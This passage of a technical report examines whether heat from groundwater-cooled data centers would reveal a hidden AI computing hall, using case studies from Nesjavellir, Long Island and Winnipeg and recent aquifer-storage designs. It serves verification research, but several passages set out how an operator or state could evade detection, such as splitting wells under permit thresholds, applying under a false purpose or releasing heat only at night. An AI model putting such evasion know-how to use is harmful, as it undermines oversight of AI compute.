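Most of the valley floor is lava that erupted after the last ice age. Rifting has opened long, nearly vertical faults in it, some of which run north-northeast from the plant toward the lake. Near the surface, the waste water spreads out through cracks in the lava. Farther down, it stays mostly within the broken rock along one or two of the faults. Monitoring wells a few hundred metres apart can therefore give very different results, and some in the lava field have stayed near 10°C or below.

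Gómez-Díaz (2020) studied this flow in a master's thesis written in cooperation with Reykjavik Energy, and the work led to a published three-dimensional model. The model covers an area of about 7 by 8 km down to the impermeable layer. In the disposal area, it treats the cracks and the solid blocks between them separately, with water flowing through the cracks and heat moving gradually into the blocks. The modellers adjusted the permeability of each rock type until the results were close to the temperatures measured from 1998 to 2018, then adjusted it again to match the tracer test.

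In the final version, the cracks in the lava and the faults are roughly as permeable as gravel horizontally, and about 100,000 times less permeable vertically. To get a reasonable match, the modellers also had to add by hand several highly permeable channels missing from the original geological model. They knew where to put them because they had two decades of temperature measurements and a tracer test. A covert operator with only a geological map and a few test wells would probably not know where the heat would come out.

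Even with the extra channels, the modelled temperature at Varmagjá is 10 to 13°C too low. The modellers suggest two reasons. The model starts with all the groundwater at 10°C and omits natural heat from the geothermal area, which had warmed Varmagjá somewhat before the plant existed. The modelled rock near the lake may also not be permeable enough, or the modelled flow may be too evenly spread, so that too little hot water reaches the spring.

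The second explanation is probably more important. Malmquist's figures put Varmagjá at 7.5 to 10.7°C before the plant, so the starting temperature of 10°C was about right and natural heat can account for a degree at most. The tracer also reached the springs faster than in the model, which suggests that the water flows faster and through narrower channels than the modellers assumed.

Someone using a model like this to look for a hidden heat source would expect broad, mild warming along the shore. The heat actually comes out in a few hot places. These are easier to recognise from a single reading, but a search that samples the shore at wide intervals could miss them.

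### Springs that were warm already

Varmagjá means roughly "warm fissure". People had noticed the warm water there long before anyone built a power plant, and a 1992 estimate puts the natural heat flow from springs in the area at 15 MW. That much natural heat could seriously confuse attempts to detect a computing hall of about 10 MW.

This led to confusion in at least one careful study of Nesjavellir. *Ecological risk assessment of Nesjavellir geothermal power plant wastewater disposal* (Wetang'ula, 2001) gave mean annual temperatures of 19.7 to 26.0°C for the warm springs during the plant's first decade. Wetang'ula judged these very close to the temperatures recorded at the same points from 1975 to 1990, and concluded that the discharge had caused only a moderate rise. Two years later, however, he and Snorrason described a marked rise from a starting temperature of 13°C.

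These temperatures are hard to reconcile with each other or with Malmquist's much lower range for the years before the plant. The researchers may have measured in different places. In August 2003 the water was about 25 to 32°C at the inner end of Varmagjá, where the springs flow in, and 12 to 23°C just outside. Measurements taken a few metres apart can therefore be mistaken for a decade of warming.

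Several kinds of evidence now link most of the warming to the plant. The temperature rose most after 1998, when the discharge increased, and it still varies with the plant's seasonal cycle. The dye and the tracer show that water from the plant reaches the springs. The spring water has also become chemically more like the brine, which is high in silica, potassium, aluminium and arsenic. In Malmquist's figures, this change grows after 1998 and fades out farther along the shore.

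A verifier looking for a data center would have less evidence, because open-loop cooling would add no foreign chemicals to the springs. Most of the heat at Nesjavellir also travels in clean water. When the plant doubled its discharge of cooling water in 2001, it increased its brine discharge by only about a quarter, and Wetang'ula and Snorrason expected the chemical signal to become more dilute even as the springs grew warmer.

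The remaining evidence would be the springs' temperature record, which would have to begin before the data hall started operating. If a 10 MW hall sent all its heat to springs that already released 15 MW, their heat output would rise by two-thirds. Regular readings from earlier years would make this increase clear. Without them, a first-time visitor would have no reason to think the warm water was unusual, because the area is volcanic.

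Readings from a nearby spring can replace missing early readings, but only if that spring stays unaffected. Wetang’ula and Snorrason used Markagjá, at the western edge of the warm zone, this way. Markagjá later warmed too, and the tracer reached it in the 2018–2019 test.

### What the heat did to the lake

Lake Thingvallavatn is one of the most closely studied lakes in Iceland. Its northernmost part belongs to a World Heritage site, and the law protects the whole lake. The lake is large and cold, and about 100 m³ of water flows into it every second, much of it at around 3 or 4°C. If all 150 to 210 MW of the plant's heat reached the lake, the inflow would warm by 0.4 to 0.5 K on average, which would be hard to notice anywhere except near the springs.

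The biological effects have been local too. With a grant from Reykjavik Energy, Snorrason, Malmquist and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of geothermal effluents on macrobenthic communities in a pristine sub-arctic lake*, compared the small animals on the lake bed at two heated and two cold sites. The water at the heated sites was 7 to 12°C warmer down to a depth of 0.4 m, but the difference had mostly disappeared by 1 m, because warm water floats and wind soon mixes it into the lake.

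Moderate warming increased life on the lake bed. Snails and midge larvae were more numerous at the heated sites than at the cold ones, and the researchers found a genus of midge not previously recorded in the lake. At the inner end of Varmagjá, where the water was hottest, snails were scarcest and at most four species of midge remained, with two heat-tolerant kinds dominating.

An ecologist might therefore detect a hidden heat source from the animals alone. Midges and snails respond to temperature over weeks or months, so they would still be evidence of the heat if the operator stopped discharging on the day of a visit. But the ecologist would need a comparison site, and natural warm springs also attract heat-tolerant species.

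Chemical harm has been harder to establish. In 2000 the springs at Eldvík had 6 micrograms of arsenic per litre, just above a Canadian guideline of 5 for protecting aquatic life. Their aluminium level was more than three times the guideline's upper limit. Malmquist reported raised selenium in lake-bed mud and raised copper in small fish, though the copper result came from only a few fish. *Snefilefni í Þingvallavatni 2019*, on trace elements in the lake, found no statistically significant increase in arsenic, lead, cadmium or mercury. Of the elements in the waste water, only copper had clearly increased in the lake.

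The operator paid for most of this monitoring. Its staff or contractors take water samples twice a year and record temperatures in wells and springs in real time. The Natural History Museum of Kópavogur studies the plants and animals. An undeclared operator would do none of this in public, but the shore is accessible and people can measure a spring without the operator's permission.

### Attempts to cool the springs

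Reykjavik Energy has been trying to reduce the warming for more than twenty years.

- From 2004 it put some of the waste water into deeper wells, and in 2005 it installed a cooling tower. Mirzaei Zarandi (2007), in *Waste water disposal at the Nesjavellir geothermal power plant*, found that the highest temperature at Varmagjá had fallen by 1.5°C from 2006. In 2012 the company said that further work had been delayed for financial reasons, and in 2015 Malmquist judged the results unsatisfactory.
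- The company tried injecting heated groundwater outside the area, through two wells 170 m deep on the heath of Mosfellsheiði. In 2016 it also tried a well at Kýrdalur, close to the plant, which reached the geothermal reservoir. According to Reykjavik Energy's *Reinjection Research and Development projects*, measurements indicated that this water was harming the production wells, and the company stopped.
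- Engineers rebuilt the cooling tower to serve two turbines instead of one, which reduced the demand for cold groundwater by a third.
- A new injection well came into use in November 2019 and another in the summer of 2023. The second took almost a quarter of all the geothermal water that the plant injected that year, although it had been running for only about half of it.
- For 2026 the company planned to start blending geothermal water into Reykjavik's heating supply, so that less of it would end up in the groundwater.

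In 2023, Reykjavik Energy reported that it was injecting more than 76% of the geothermal fluid it extracted, and that heat was still coming out in wells and springs near the lake. That percentage covers only the brine and condensed steam. It excludes heated fresh groundwater, which accounted for about four-fifths of the heat in figures from the early 2000s. Some of the injected fluid also goes into wells above the impermeable layer and can reach the springs from there.

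The most effective remedies have been those a covert operator would want to avoid. A cooling tower visibly releases heat into the air, and a heating network needs pipes to thousands of customers. Injection below the impermeable layer would keep the heat out of the springs, but it needs expensive wells and can leave other traces, such as the earthquakes at the company's nearby Hellisheiði plant.

The plant also risks warming its own water supply, because the warm zone could reach the pumps at Grámelur. Wetang’ula warned about this in 2001. The supply wells are several kilometres from the disposal area, but the operator still has to worry about thermal breakthrough because the lava carries heat toward both the springs and the pumps.

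### What happens if the injection continues or stops

The modellers simulated two scenarios, both starting in 2020. In the first, the plant keeps injecting at the rates and temperatures of 2018 and 2019. After 20 years, most of the shallow lava field is above 25°C, and the groundwater near the lake, including the area around Grámelur, reaches 30 to 40°C. The springs level off at around 35°C. Deeper down, water at 50 to 60°C moves toward the shore along the main fault.

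In the second scenario, all injection and pumping stop at once. Water near the surface cools quickly because cold groundwater keeps flushing the cracks, and it is back to 12 or 13°C within ten years. Deeper down, around the injection wells, the rock has absorbed heat for longer and less water moves through it. Temperatures there are still above 30°C after ten years, and the modellers expect the rock to take more than 20 years to cool.

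Nobody has tested the forecast of rapid recovery, and there are reasons to doubt its timing. The model holds all its outer boundaries at 10°C, so its groundwater was certain to return to that temperature eventually. It also underestimates the flow near the springs, which would make the real recovery faster. But Reykjavik Energy reported in 2020 that the groundwater had not cooled, although the discharge of geothermal fluid had been at a record low for three years. The company did not know why, but suggested that the injected fluid was mixing with the groundwater along underground paths, or that the improvements had not yet had time to work. Continuing discharge of heated cooling water could also be part of the reason.

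If the forecast is roughly right, the springs would show signs of a data center for at most a few years after it closed. After that, an inspector would have to measure temperatures deep underground near the old injection wells, where the rock could stay warm for decades.

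## Long Island, Winnipeg and the rules on returning warm water

At Pawsey and Nesjavellir, a single well-known owner puts heat into the ground. Under a city, hundreds of owners may return warm water to the same aquifer, and any of them could have warmed a given well. Shops and theatres on Long Island, New York, have used groundwater for cooling since the 1930s, and buildings in Winnipeg, Manitoba, since the 1940s. Officials and researchers in both places counted wells and measured temperatures, so their records give some idea of how much an authority finds out about such systems.

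### Why New York made owners return the water

*Ground-water for air-conditioning on Long Island, New York* (Leggette and Brashears, 1938) described a rush to cool buildings with well water. Theatres, restaurants, stores and ice makers drilled wells because the ground was highly permeable and the equipment was cheap. But wells in western Long Island were already pumping too much water. The water table had fallen below sea level across more than 40 square miles (about 100 km²), which allows salt water to move in from the coast.

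In 1933 the state legislature required anyone building a well with a capacity above 100,000 gallons a day (4.4 litres a second) to get approval from the State Water Power and Control Commission. The commission then adopted a policy requiring new cooling wells to return their water to the ground. A later USGS report on Queens, in western Long Island, dates the power to require this to 1936, so the commission may at first have relied on its power to refuse approval. The report gives the threshold as 70 gallons a minute, almost the same flow as 100,000 gallons a day. In 1954 the threshold fell to 45 gallons a minute (2.8 litres a second).

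These flows are small. With a temperature rise of 10 K, 4.4 litres a second removes 0.18 MW of heat, enough to cool about 180 H100-equivalents. A computing hall large enough to be worth hiding would have needed many times that flow, and therefore approval.

The legislature was trying to save water, but its law probably warmed the ground, because returned cooling water carries heat into the aquifer that would otherwise go down the sewer. The commission accepted this in exchange for a higher water table. In neighbouring Brooklyn, USGS credits the return rule with part of the fall in industrial pumping. That fall and the end of pumping for public supply in 1947 allowed the water table to recover across most of the borough by 1965.

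The law also produced records of groundwater use. Industrial groundwater use in Queens before 1933 is not accurately known, according to the USGS report. A region with plenty of water may never have had a reason to keep such records, and open-loop cooling would not give it one, because it removes no net water from the aquifer. An operator looking for a place with poor well records would therefore do best where water is abundant.

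### Two hundred wells in ten years

A USGS bibliography of research on putting water underground summarises three papers on the Long Island wells, all by Brashears, alone or with Leggette. The table gives the papers' figures, converted to litres.

| Year | Recharge wells operating | Average flow per well, litres a second | Total flow, litres a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 105 | 20 | about 2,100 |
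| 1940 | 142 | 9 | about 1,300 |
| 1944 | more than 200 | 13 | about 2,600 |

The drop in 1940 is odd, since the number of wells had grown by a third. The averages may cover different parts of the cooling season.

The water went back between 1 and 11 K warmer than it came up. In the summer of 1944, the wells were therefore putting between 12 and 120 MW of heat into the ground, or about 65 MW if the average rise was about 6 K. The average well took about 0.3 MW. Most of this heat came from air conditioning, which runs for only part of the year, so the annual total was much lower than the heat from a computing hall of the same power.

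The range also shows how heat accounting could miss a data center. A verifier would add up the heat from every registered system in a city, compare it with the warming of the aquifer and look for an excess. On Long Island, even with a full count of wells and their flows, uncertainty about temperatures made the heat total uncertain by over 100 MW, which would have hidden a 10 MW hall. The calculation would need the injection temperature at each system, which owners can easily measure but many registers do not record.

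Some of the recharge wells could take 62 litres a second. If the water were 30 K warmer, which cooling chips with warm water would allow, one of these wells could dispose of almost 8 MW of heat.

Keeping the wells open took some care. Pipes that ended above the water table let air into the falling water, and minerals settled out and blocked the screen. By the 1940s about three-quarters of the wells discharged below the water table, which generally worked better. Silt was a problem for both kinds of well. Leggette and Brashears estimated that one ounce of silt in every 100 gallons would leave more than 11 tons in a well over an air-conditioning season.

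### How the ground warmed

After less than two years of measurements, some wells on Long Island had not warmed and others had warmed by up to 5 K. USGS went on to measure temperatures in about 350 wells, beginning in 1936. By 1941, Brashears had reported that the water had warmed by as much as 11 K in the middle of some groups of recharge wells and was gradually warming across a considerable part of western Long Island.

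The largest warming in the ground thus equaled the largest temperature rise in the cooling systems, as expected behind the thermal front. Brashears found no serious warming where the wells were far apart or where a layer of clay or similar material separated them.

He therefore advised owners with little land to put the supply and recharge wells at different depths. Water usually moves more easily sideways than up or down, so a vertical gap can partly replace a horizontal one. This would let a covert operator on a small site avoid the pipeline of several hundred metres that a long-lived doublet otherwise needs. The heat would still get through eventually. In the Pawsey simulations, it crossed a few metres of clay within a few years.

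A department store in downtown Indianapolis put warm water from its air conditioning into an abandoned well during the summers of 1937 and 1938, then stopped because its main supply well had begun to warm. Thermal breakthrough occurred within two summers, though the USGS bibliography does not give the distance between the wells.

By 1967 several hundred wells in Queens were supplying cooling systems, and some had done so for decades. The systems pumped 10 to 15 million gallons a day, or about 440 to 660 litres a second, and returned practically all of it. If the water warmed by about 6 K, the middle of the range from the 1940s, the returned water carried 11 to 17 MW of heat.

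In most of the county, groundwater in the shallowest aquifer was still between 11 and 14°C. But in Jamaica, a business district where many large firms used wells, USGS reported water as hot as 32°C. That is about 20 K above the natural temperature, much more than any one system added in the 1940s. Owners there were probably pumping up water that they or their neighbours had already warmed, then warming it again. Some cooling equipment may also have run hotter by then.

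Air conditioning that relied on groundwater alone needed water at about 16°C or below. Some businesses in Queens had to accept less efficient cooling, and others abandoned their systems.

A modern computing hall with chips cooled by warm water could have kept running even at 32°C. A hidden hall in such a district might therefore ruin its neighbours' air conditioning years before its own cooling failed. The neighbours' electricity bills would rise, giving them a good reason to look for the source of the heat.

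They might not find out. The water in the shallow aquifer moved about 0.46 m a day where no large wells disturbed it. If the heat moved 2.7 times more slowly, as in wet sand, it drifted about 60 m a year, or nearly 2 km between 1937 and 1967. Pumping would also have drawn it in other directions. If someone found hot water in Jamaica, the heat could have come from a shop that had closed long before, or from any of several hundred working wells.

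### Winnipeg's thin aquifer

Winnipeg's hotels, apartment blocks and factories draw on an aquifer of limestone and similar carbonate rock. *Geohydrology of the metropolitan Winnipeg area as related to groundwater supply* (Render, 1970) describes it as a confined aquifer in the cracked upper 15 m of a much thicker layer of rock, beneath 9 to 60 m of glacial deposits. Users were then pumping 13.6 billion litres a year from it, or about 430 litres a second on average.

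Most of the city's open-loop systems return their water to the rock it came from. Susanto's *Assessment of geothermal energy extracted from upper carbonate aquifer* mapped the systems, their wells and the amount of water each used, then estimated the heat going in and out. Some systems heat buildings in winter as well as cooling them in summer, so they take heat back out of the ground, but by this estimate up to 80% of the heat went into the aquifer.

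Ferguson (2004), in *Groundwater and heat flow in southeastern Manitoba*, found that at most sites the production well's water warmed by a few degrees in the first few years. He judged the practice unsustainable and wanted future projects to include plans to prevent further warming. Susanto found that simple formulas for breakthrough time, well temperature and plume size agreed well with recorded data and with a full numerical model. This is some evidence that formulas like the one for doublets can be useful for at least a first estimate, even in cracked rock.

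Susanto (2015), in *The Impact of an Open Loop Geothermal System with Multiple Wells*, modelled one system in Winnipeg's Tuxedo area. After three years of simulated operation, the warmed area measured 600 by 660 m. The production wells had warmed by 0.5 K within two years and by 1 K within three. The system drew more water for cooling than for heating, which was the main cause of the warming in both the model and the measurements.

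A fairly weak source can produce a footprint of this size. If the upper 15 m of rock had warmed by an average of 1 K across the whole area, it would have gained about 17 million megajoules, which a steady 0.2 MW source could supply in three years. The aquifer is thin, so the heat spreads sideways. This helps a verifier, because more wells will be in warmed ground, but it also makes neighbouring systems overlap sooner.

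Overlap can also help an owner. *Case Studies of Geothermal System Response to Perturbations in Groundwater Flow* (Abesser, 2021) points out that interference between systems may be good or bad, depending on how they are used. A building that uses the ground for heating runs better on a neighbour's waste heat. A covert hall surrounded by such buildings might get no complaints, and the buildings would remove some of the heat that could reveal it.

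### Telling injected heat from heat leaking out of buildings

Winnipeg's aquifer is several degrees warmer than the same rock in the surrounding countryside, and cooling systems account for only part of the difference. Buildings also lose heat through their basements all year. Abesser lists pavements, tunnels and sewers as further sources. Such heat can disturb underground temperatures to depths of 100 m or more.

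Ferguson used numerical models to work out how much of the warming could come from buildings. Their heat could raise the temperature by up to 5 K, mostly in the first few decades after construction. Injected water could warm the aquifer by a similar amount, but much faster.

Injected water warms the aquifer faster because it carries its heat straight in, while heat from a basement has to conduct down through clay and other glacial material before it reaches the rock. The time this takes increases with the square of the distance. If heat spreads about 8 m in 3.3 years, as in the earlier wet sand example, it needs around four years to cross 9 m and more than 45 years to cross 30 m.

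A verifier with two sets of readings a few years apart could therefore distinguish injected heat from heat leaking out of buildings. A rise of 3 K over three years under an old neighbourhood is unlikely to come from basements. If the verifier can visit only once, the change of temperature with depth may help. Heat from buildings should make the ground warmest near the top, whereas recent injection should leave a warm layer at the depth of the aquifer, with cooler ground above it. After a few decades, conduction would blur this pattern.

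In *Subsurface Thermal Anomalies From Low Temperature Geothermal Systems*, Watters and Ferguson used depth in this way at a community centre near Halifax, Nova Scotia. Its system circulates fluid through sealed pipes in 12 boreholes, each about 152 m deep, and takes no groundwater. They measured temperatures in three shallow monitoring wells on 1 and 30 April 2009. The temperature had changed most at the bottom of each well, so the cause was probably the boreholes and not the spring weather. Conduction could not have carried the change that far in the months since the system started, so moving groundwater must have carried it. From the distance and the time, they estimated that the water moved roughly 1 m a day.

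Soon after the system started, it leaked several hundred litres of antifreeze, and investigators drilled the three wells to look for it. Without the leak, nobody would have measured the temperature change.

Watters and Ferguson also modelled ten years of heating from a small 5 kW source, with groundwater moving past it at different speeds. Noticeable warming (more than 1 K) was most likely with a groundwater flux of about 3 m a year. In faster water the plume was longer but cooler. An operator in a city where the ground is already a few degrees too warm might hope that faster groundwater would disperse the heat.

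Open-loop cooling on the scale of a computing hall would make that difficult, because the plume may start out 30 K above the natural temperature. Warm ground under a city could hide the plume's outer edges, where the rise is 5 K or less, so an inspector would have to get closer to be sure. Lawful cooling systems would hide the plume better, because they can produce equally hot water.

### What the rules put on record

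New York still uses the 1933 threshold. According to USGS's *Long Island Water Use*, any system that can withdraw 100,000 gallons a day or more needs a state permit and has to send annual reports to the Department of Environmental Conservation. A 10 MW data hall that warms the water by 30 K would pump about 1.8 million gallons a day, which is 18 times the threshold, or 55 times if it warms the water by only 10 K.

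The present rule applies to the whole system. The 1933 law, as Leggette and Brashears describe it, applied to the capacity of a single well, so an owner could in theory have drilled 19 small wells for the same hall, each below the limit.

Annual reports can also suggest what a well is cooling. An office air conditioner pumps much less in winter than in summer, so it uses a small part of its capacity over a year, while a computing hall pumps at nearly the same rate all year. If a cold store or office block used 90% of its permitted water, a verifier would have a reason to visit. The verifier could also assume a plausible temperature rise and use the permitted flow to calculate an upper limit on the heat.

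Federal rules in the United States require less. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sorts injection wells into classes, and wells that return water from air conditioning or heat pumps belong to Class V, which covers mostly shallow wells. Class I, for deep disposal of waste, has much stricter requirements. A Class V well usually needs no individual permit because the regulation itself authorises it, as long as the owner submits basic information for an inventory and does not endanger drinking water.

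The inventory form records where the facility is, who owns it, what type of wells it has and whether they are in use. Nobody has to inspect the site before injection starts, so the EPA often learns of a well only if the owner or a state agency reports it. In its 1999 national study of Class V wells, the EPA published estimated totals alongside the numbers on file because it knew the files were incomplete. If the inventory map shows no wells at a site, that is therefore weak evidence that none exist. Federal rules set no temperature limit for these wells, although a state may add one.

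Some European rules deal directly with heat.

- In the Netherlands, which has thousands of ATES systems, permits generally limit injected water to 25°C. They also forbid a system to build up a surplus of heat in the ground over the years, and the operator has to meter the water and energy. A computing hall that injected water at 45°C all year would break both limits. It could comply only by injecting cooler water and removing the heat again in winter.
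- Switzerland's Water Protection Ordinance allows a change of at most 3°C from the natural temperature of the groundwater, with an exception for the immediate surroundings of a system. Official guidance draws the boundary 100 m downstream. In the 20 m aquifer used in earlier examples, 1 MW injected at a rise of 30 K would warm the ground out to 100 m in well under two years, even with no natural flow.

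Such limits make an honest operator measure and report temperatures, and they give neighbours grounds to complain. England's Environment Agency also published a 155-page report on thermal plumes in 2024, so officials are paying attention to heat in groundwater in places where the main concern used to be water volumes.

But regulators can enforce a limit on an unregistered system only if somebody measures the water near it. Watters and Ferguson complained that Canadian systems had little monitoring, that few people checked how finished systems had performed, and that many installers did not seem concerned. Canada had more than 30,000 known geothermal systems by then, most of them much smaller than a computing hall. They wrote that existing regulations did not necessarily give officials a way to assess heat that crossed a property boundary.

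### Would a regulator notice an unregistered system?

An operator who breaks the rules on returning warm water is probably more likely to be caught on Long Island than in most places. *U.S. Geological Survey Hydrologic Monitoring on Long Island, New York* reports about 550 groundwater-monitoring wells across the island's roughly 3,600 km², or about one for every 6.5 km².

Suppose a 10 MW hall injects water warmed by 30 K into an aquifer 20 m thick. The warm zone would cover about 0.2 km² after one year and about 1 km² after five. If the monitoring wells were evenly spaced, the chance that one stood in the warm zone would be about 3% after one year and 16% after five. The true figures are probably lower, because many wells sample a different depth. The warm zone of a 100 MW hall would be far more likely to reach a monitoring well, since it would cover about 2 km² after one year and equal the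 average area per well after three.

Even then, someone would have to check the temperature. Kathryn Smith, of Dalhousie University in Halifax, notes that few places have dedicated groundwater temperature monitoring, but that the pressure sensors in monitoring wells often record temperature too. Agencies may therefore already hold years of readings that nobody has examined for this purpose. Searching these archives for wells that suddenly warmed would take a verifier little effort, and the operator could not undo warming that the sensors had already recorded.

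On this evidence, a regulator with a dense network might miss a 10 MW hall for several years if the operator never applied for a permit and the neighbours did not use wells. The regulator would be much more likely to know about an operator who applied under a false purpose, but applying could still be safer for the operator, because officials expect wells at a registered cold store and nobody has to explain the drilling rigs. A false application would describe an ordinary project, so it might not draw the attention that Pawsey's licence drew to an unusual one.

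### A private operator and a state

A state can hide its wells more easily than a company can. A company has to fool a regulator who wants to find the wells and can inspect the site, while a state that builds its own data center can exempt the site from the rules or tell the regulator to keep quiet. In the United States, the Safe Drinking Water Act, the basis for the EPA's injection rules, allows the president to exempt federal sites from its requirements.

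The regulator at a state site may know everything about the wells and still be no help to a foreign verifier. The claim that regulators would notice is therefore much more convincing for a private data hall than for a military one. The table shows which records a verifier might find in each case.

| Record | Company hiding from its regulator | State exempting its own military site |
|---|---|---|
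| Permit and annual water reports | None if the company never applies; location and volume if it applies under a false purpose | None, or secret |
| Driller's log of each well | Often on file, because many authorities require drillers to submit one | Held by the military or its contractor |
| Temperatures in public monitoring wells | Available, and outside the company's control | Available only if the state publishes them |
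| Temperatures in neighbours' wells | Available | Available outside the fence, if people there can speak freely |
| Geological maps and well records from before construction | Available | Available if the state had already published them |

A company would have trouble keeping the drillers quiet. They need to know how deep to go and how much water to expect, and a drilling firm that normally files its logs takes a risk by leaving some out. A state can use army engineers instead, and choose the aquifer with help from its own geological survey, which may have better data than any outsider.

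Older records are harder for a state to withdraw once published. They can show a verifier which military sites lie above an aquifer that could take the heat, and they may include natural groundwater temperatures from before the site existed. If a state stops publishing readings from monitoring wells around one such site but continues to publish the rest, verifiers have a reason to look there, although states withhold data around military bases for many other reasons. The agreement would determine whether inspectors could demand the missing readings.

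## Seasonal heat storage designed for data centers

Owners on Long Island and in Winnipeg drilled their wells to cool shops, offices and hotels. Engineers in the United States and the Netherlands have since designed well systems for data centers, mostly for seasonal heat storage. Such storage would give an operator an ordinary reason to have wells beside a data center. But the operator would also need outdoor coolers or buildings to heat, because a balanced storage system only postpones the release of heat.

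### One year in an aquifer store

The simplest ATES system for a data center has a cold well and a warm well. In summer, pumps draw water from the cold well, pass it through a heat exchanger where it absorbs heat from the data hall's coolant, and inject it into the warm well. By autumn, a large body of warm water and rock surrounds the warm well, and the cold zone around the cold well has shrunk.

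In winter the operator reverses the flow. Pumps bring the warm water back up, outdoor coolers chill it with cold air, and it returns to the cold well for the next summer. The hall is still producing heat, so its coolers have to remove that heat and the stored summer heat at the same time.

If the ground is no warmer at the end of the year than at the start, it has kept none of the heat. Everything the computers produced has left at the surface. If it all leaves through coolers, their average output while they run is

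cooler output = computing load ÷ fraction of the year the coolers run

Storing heat lets the operator choose when to release it, but the shorter the release period, the more heat the coolers must release at once. The coolers for a 10 MW hall release an average of 10 MW if they run all year, 20 MW if they run only in the colder half of the year, and 30 MW if they run only eight hours a night, perhaps to avoid satellites that measure heat. Colder air removes more heat per fan, so the number of fans need not grow quite in proportion to the heat released at once. Idle coolers are still visible in ordinary daytime photographs.

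Heating buildings with the waste heat could replace some or all of the coolers. A 10 MW hall produces about 88 GWh of heat a year, enough for nearly 9,000 homes if each needs around 10 MWh. The homeowners would know where their heat came from. A military base or a group of large greenhouses might use the heat with fewer outsiders involved.

### A design for a 5 MW hall in Colorado

The most detailed public design is in *Techno-economic performance of reservoir thermal energy storage for data center cooling system* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at three US national laboratories. They simulated 20 years of storage for a 5 MW hall (enough power for about 5,000 H100-equivalents) in Golden, Colorado, with a layout based on a real computing center at what is now the National Laboratory of the Rockies. They use "reservoir thermal energy storage" to mean the ATES cycle in deeper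 water that is usually too salty to drink.

The design has two warm wells and two cold wells, each 275 m deep, in a layer of conglomerate about 105 m thick. Coolant enters the hall at 21°C and leaves at 34°C. At the full flow of 92 litres a second, this 13 K rise corresponds to 5 MW of heat. On the other side of the heat exchanger, groundwater comes up at about 17.5°C and returns at 31°C.

Outdoor dry coolers and the wells share the cooling, and the outdoor temperature determines how much each provides. The table shows the averages for the scenario with only storage and dry coolers.

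| Outdoor air | Hours a year | Heat released by the dry coolers | Heat entering or leaving the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10°C | 4,546 | 6.6 MW | 1.6 MW leaving |
| 10 to 34°C | 4,202 | 3.2 MW | 1.8 MW entering |
| Above 34°C | 12 | none | 5 MW entering |

Based on these averages, the ground takes in about 7.6 GWh of heat a year, or 17% of the 44 GWh that the computers produce. The dry coolers remove nearly all of that heat in winter. About 99% of the hall's heat therefore leaves through the dry coolers, and the rest could be rounding error in the averages.

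The coolers release twice as much heat in the cold part of the year as in the warm part. At times they recharge the store at up to 5.1 MW while also removing the hall's own 5 MW. Someone who estimated the size of the hall from the heat released at that peak would get about twice the true figure. The store reduces the equipment needed at the surface, but it doesn't eliminate the fans that a satellite analyst would look for. It replaces the chillers (refrigeration machines that make cold water in hot weather), and Oh and colleagues also spent somewhat less on dry coolers than in their comparison case without storage.

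A second storage scenario sends half the hall's heat to the building's hot water supply for half the year. The next table compares both scenarios with a conventional system of chillers and dry coolers.

| | Chillers and dry coolers | Storage and dry coolers | Storage, dry coolers and heat recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for cooling, GWh a year | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Heat removed per unit of electricity | 11.8 | 39.7 | 54.1 |
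| Highest electricity demand for cooling | 2.1 MW | 0.21 MW | 0.11 MW |
| Cost per MWh of cooling over 20 years | $15 | $5.70 | $5 |

At the assumed $200 a metre, all four wells cost $220,000, which is trivial compared with the price of 5,000 advanced chips. The cost of drilling to this depth would therefore not deter a covert operator.

The simulated store kept its cooling capacity for the full 20 years. The water from the warm wells in winter warmed at first, then levelled off at 29.5°C. In the scenario with heat recovery, the cold wells also warmed slightly after the tenth year because the winter chilling did not quite match the summer's heat. When Oh and colleagues extended their cost calculation to 50 years, they put the loss of cooling at only about 1%.

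These results depend on generous assumptions. The 20-year model is two-dimensional and leaves out the rise of warm water and heat loss to the layers above and below. In a two-year comparison with three-dimensional models, these simplifications changed the temperature at the cold well by only 0.2°C. Oh and colleagues also assumed that the wells would never need maintenance, which looks optimistic given the warnings about clogging at Pawsey. The pressure difference between the warm and cold wells reached about 2 MPa, or 20 times atmospheric pressure, and they warned that faster injection could fracture the rock.

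### Houston and the 100 MW example

*Addressing Data Center Cooling Needs* examined Houston, Texas, as a typical location for cryptocurrency mining. It concluded that storage combined with dry coolers, which the Colorado design also uses, could reliably cool a 30 MW data center running at 27°C. The Houston data center is six times the size of the Colorado one, and its climate is much warmer than Colorado's, where winters are cold.

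The higher operating temperature probably helps a good deal. Oh and colleagues assumed that a dry cooler can bring water to within 6 K of the outdoor temperature, so the air has to be below 15°C to supply water at 21°C, but only below 21°C to supply it at 27°C. Houston has many more hours below 21°C than below 15°C.

*Data Centers and Subsurface Thermal Energy Storage*, a report on both projects and a third site, found all the systems technically feasible for at least 20 years. The third site was a 70 MW data center in Virginia (Halusker, 2025, *NLR Analysis Identifies Reservoir Thermal Energy Storage as a Solution*). The report's main conditions for storage to make economic sense were a shallow, thick and permeable formation with undrinkable water, and a free or cheap way to chill that water. Dry coolers can do this in mild climates. Elsewhere, operators could run chillers when electricity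 is cheap.

Chillers add to the heat at the surface, because the electricity they use also becomes heat. In *Reducing Data Center Peak Cooling Demand and Energy Costs*, Winick, Kitz and Adams (2025) described a hypothetical 100 MW data center in Texas with a heat store, a chiller and dry coolers. On a cool spring day, the chiller would use 20 MW of electricity for every 100 MW of heat it removed, so about 120 MW would go into the air. During the hottest hours of summer, the chiller and dry coolers would be switched off, and the store would take all the heat from the data center.

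A thermal image from such an afternoon might show almost no heat at the coolers of a 100 MW site. In spring, when the chiller was cooling both the hall and the store, the coolers would release more heat than the computers produced. Images from several seasons should therefore reveal a site that a verifier could miss using summer images alone.

### The 2026 studies

The same laboratory then studied storage on the scale of the largest AI sites. *Project Phase 1 Report* (2026) covers 1,000 MW of computing and auxiliary load in Maricopa County, Arizona, and Loudoun County, Virginia. The stores hold from 4 GWh to more than 1,000 GWh of heat. Dry coolers and chillers again release the heat, using as little as 10 MW of electricity in cold weather and as much as 300 MW on hot summer days. Without storage, the site would therefore need a grid connection of at least 1,300 MW.

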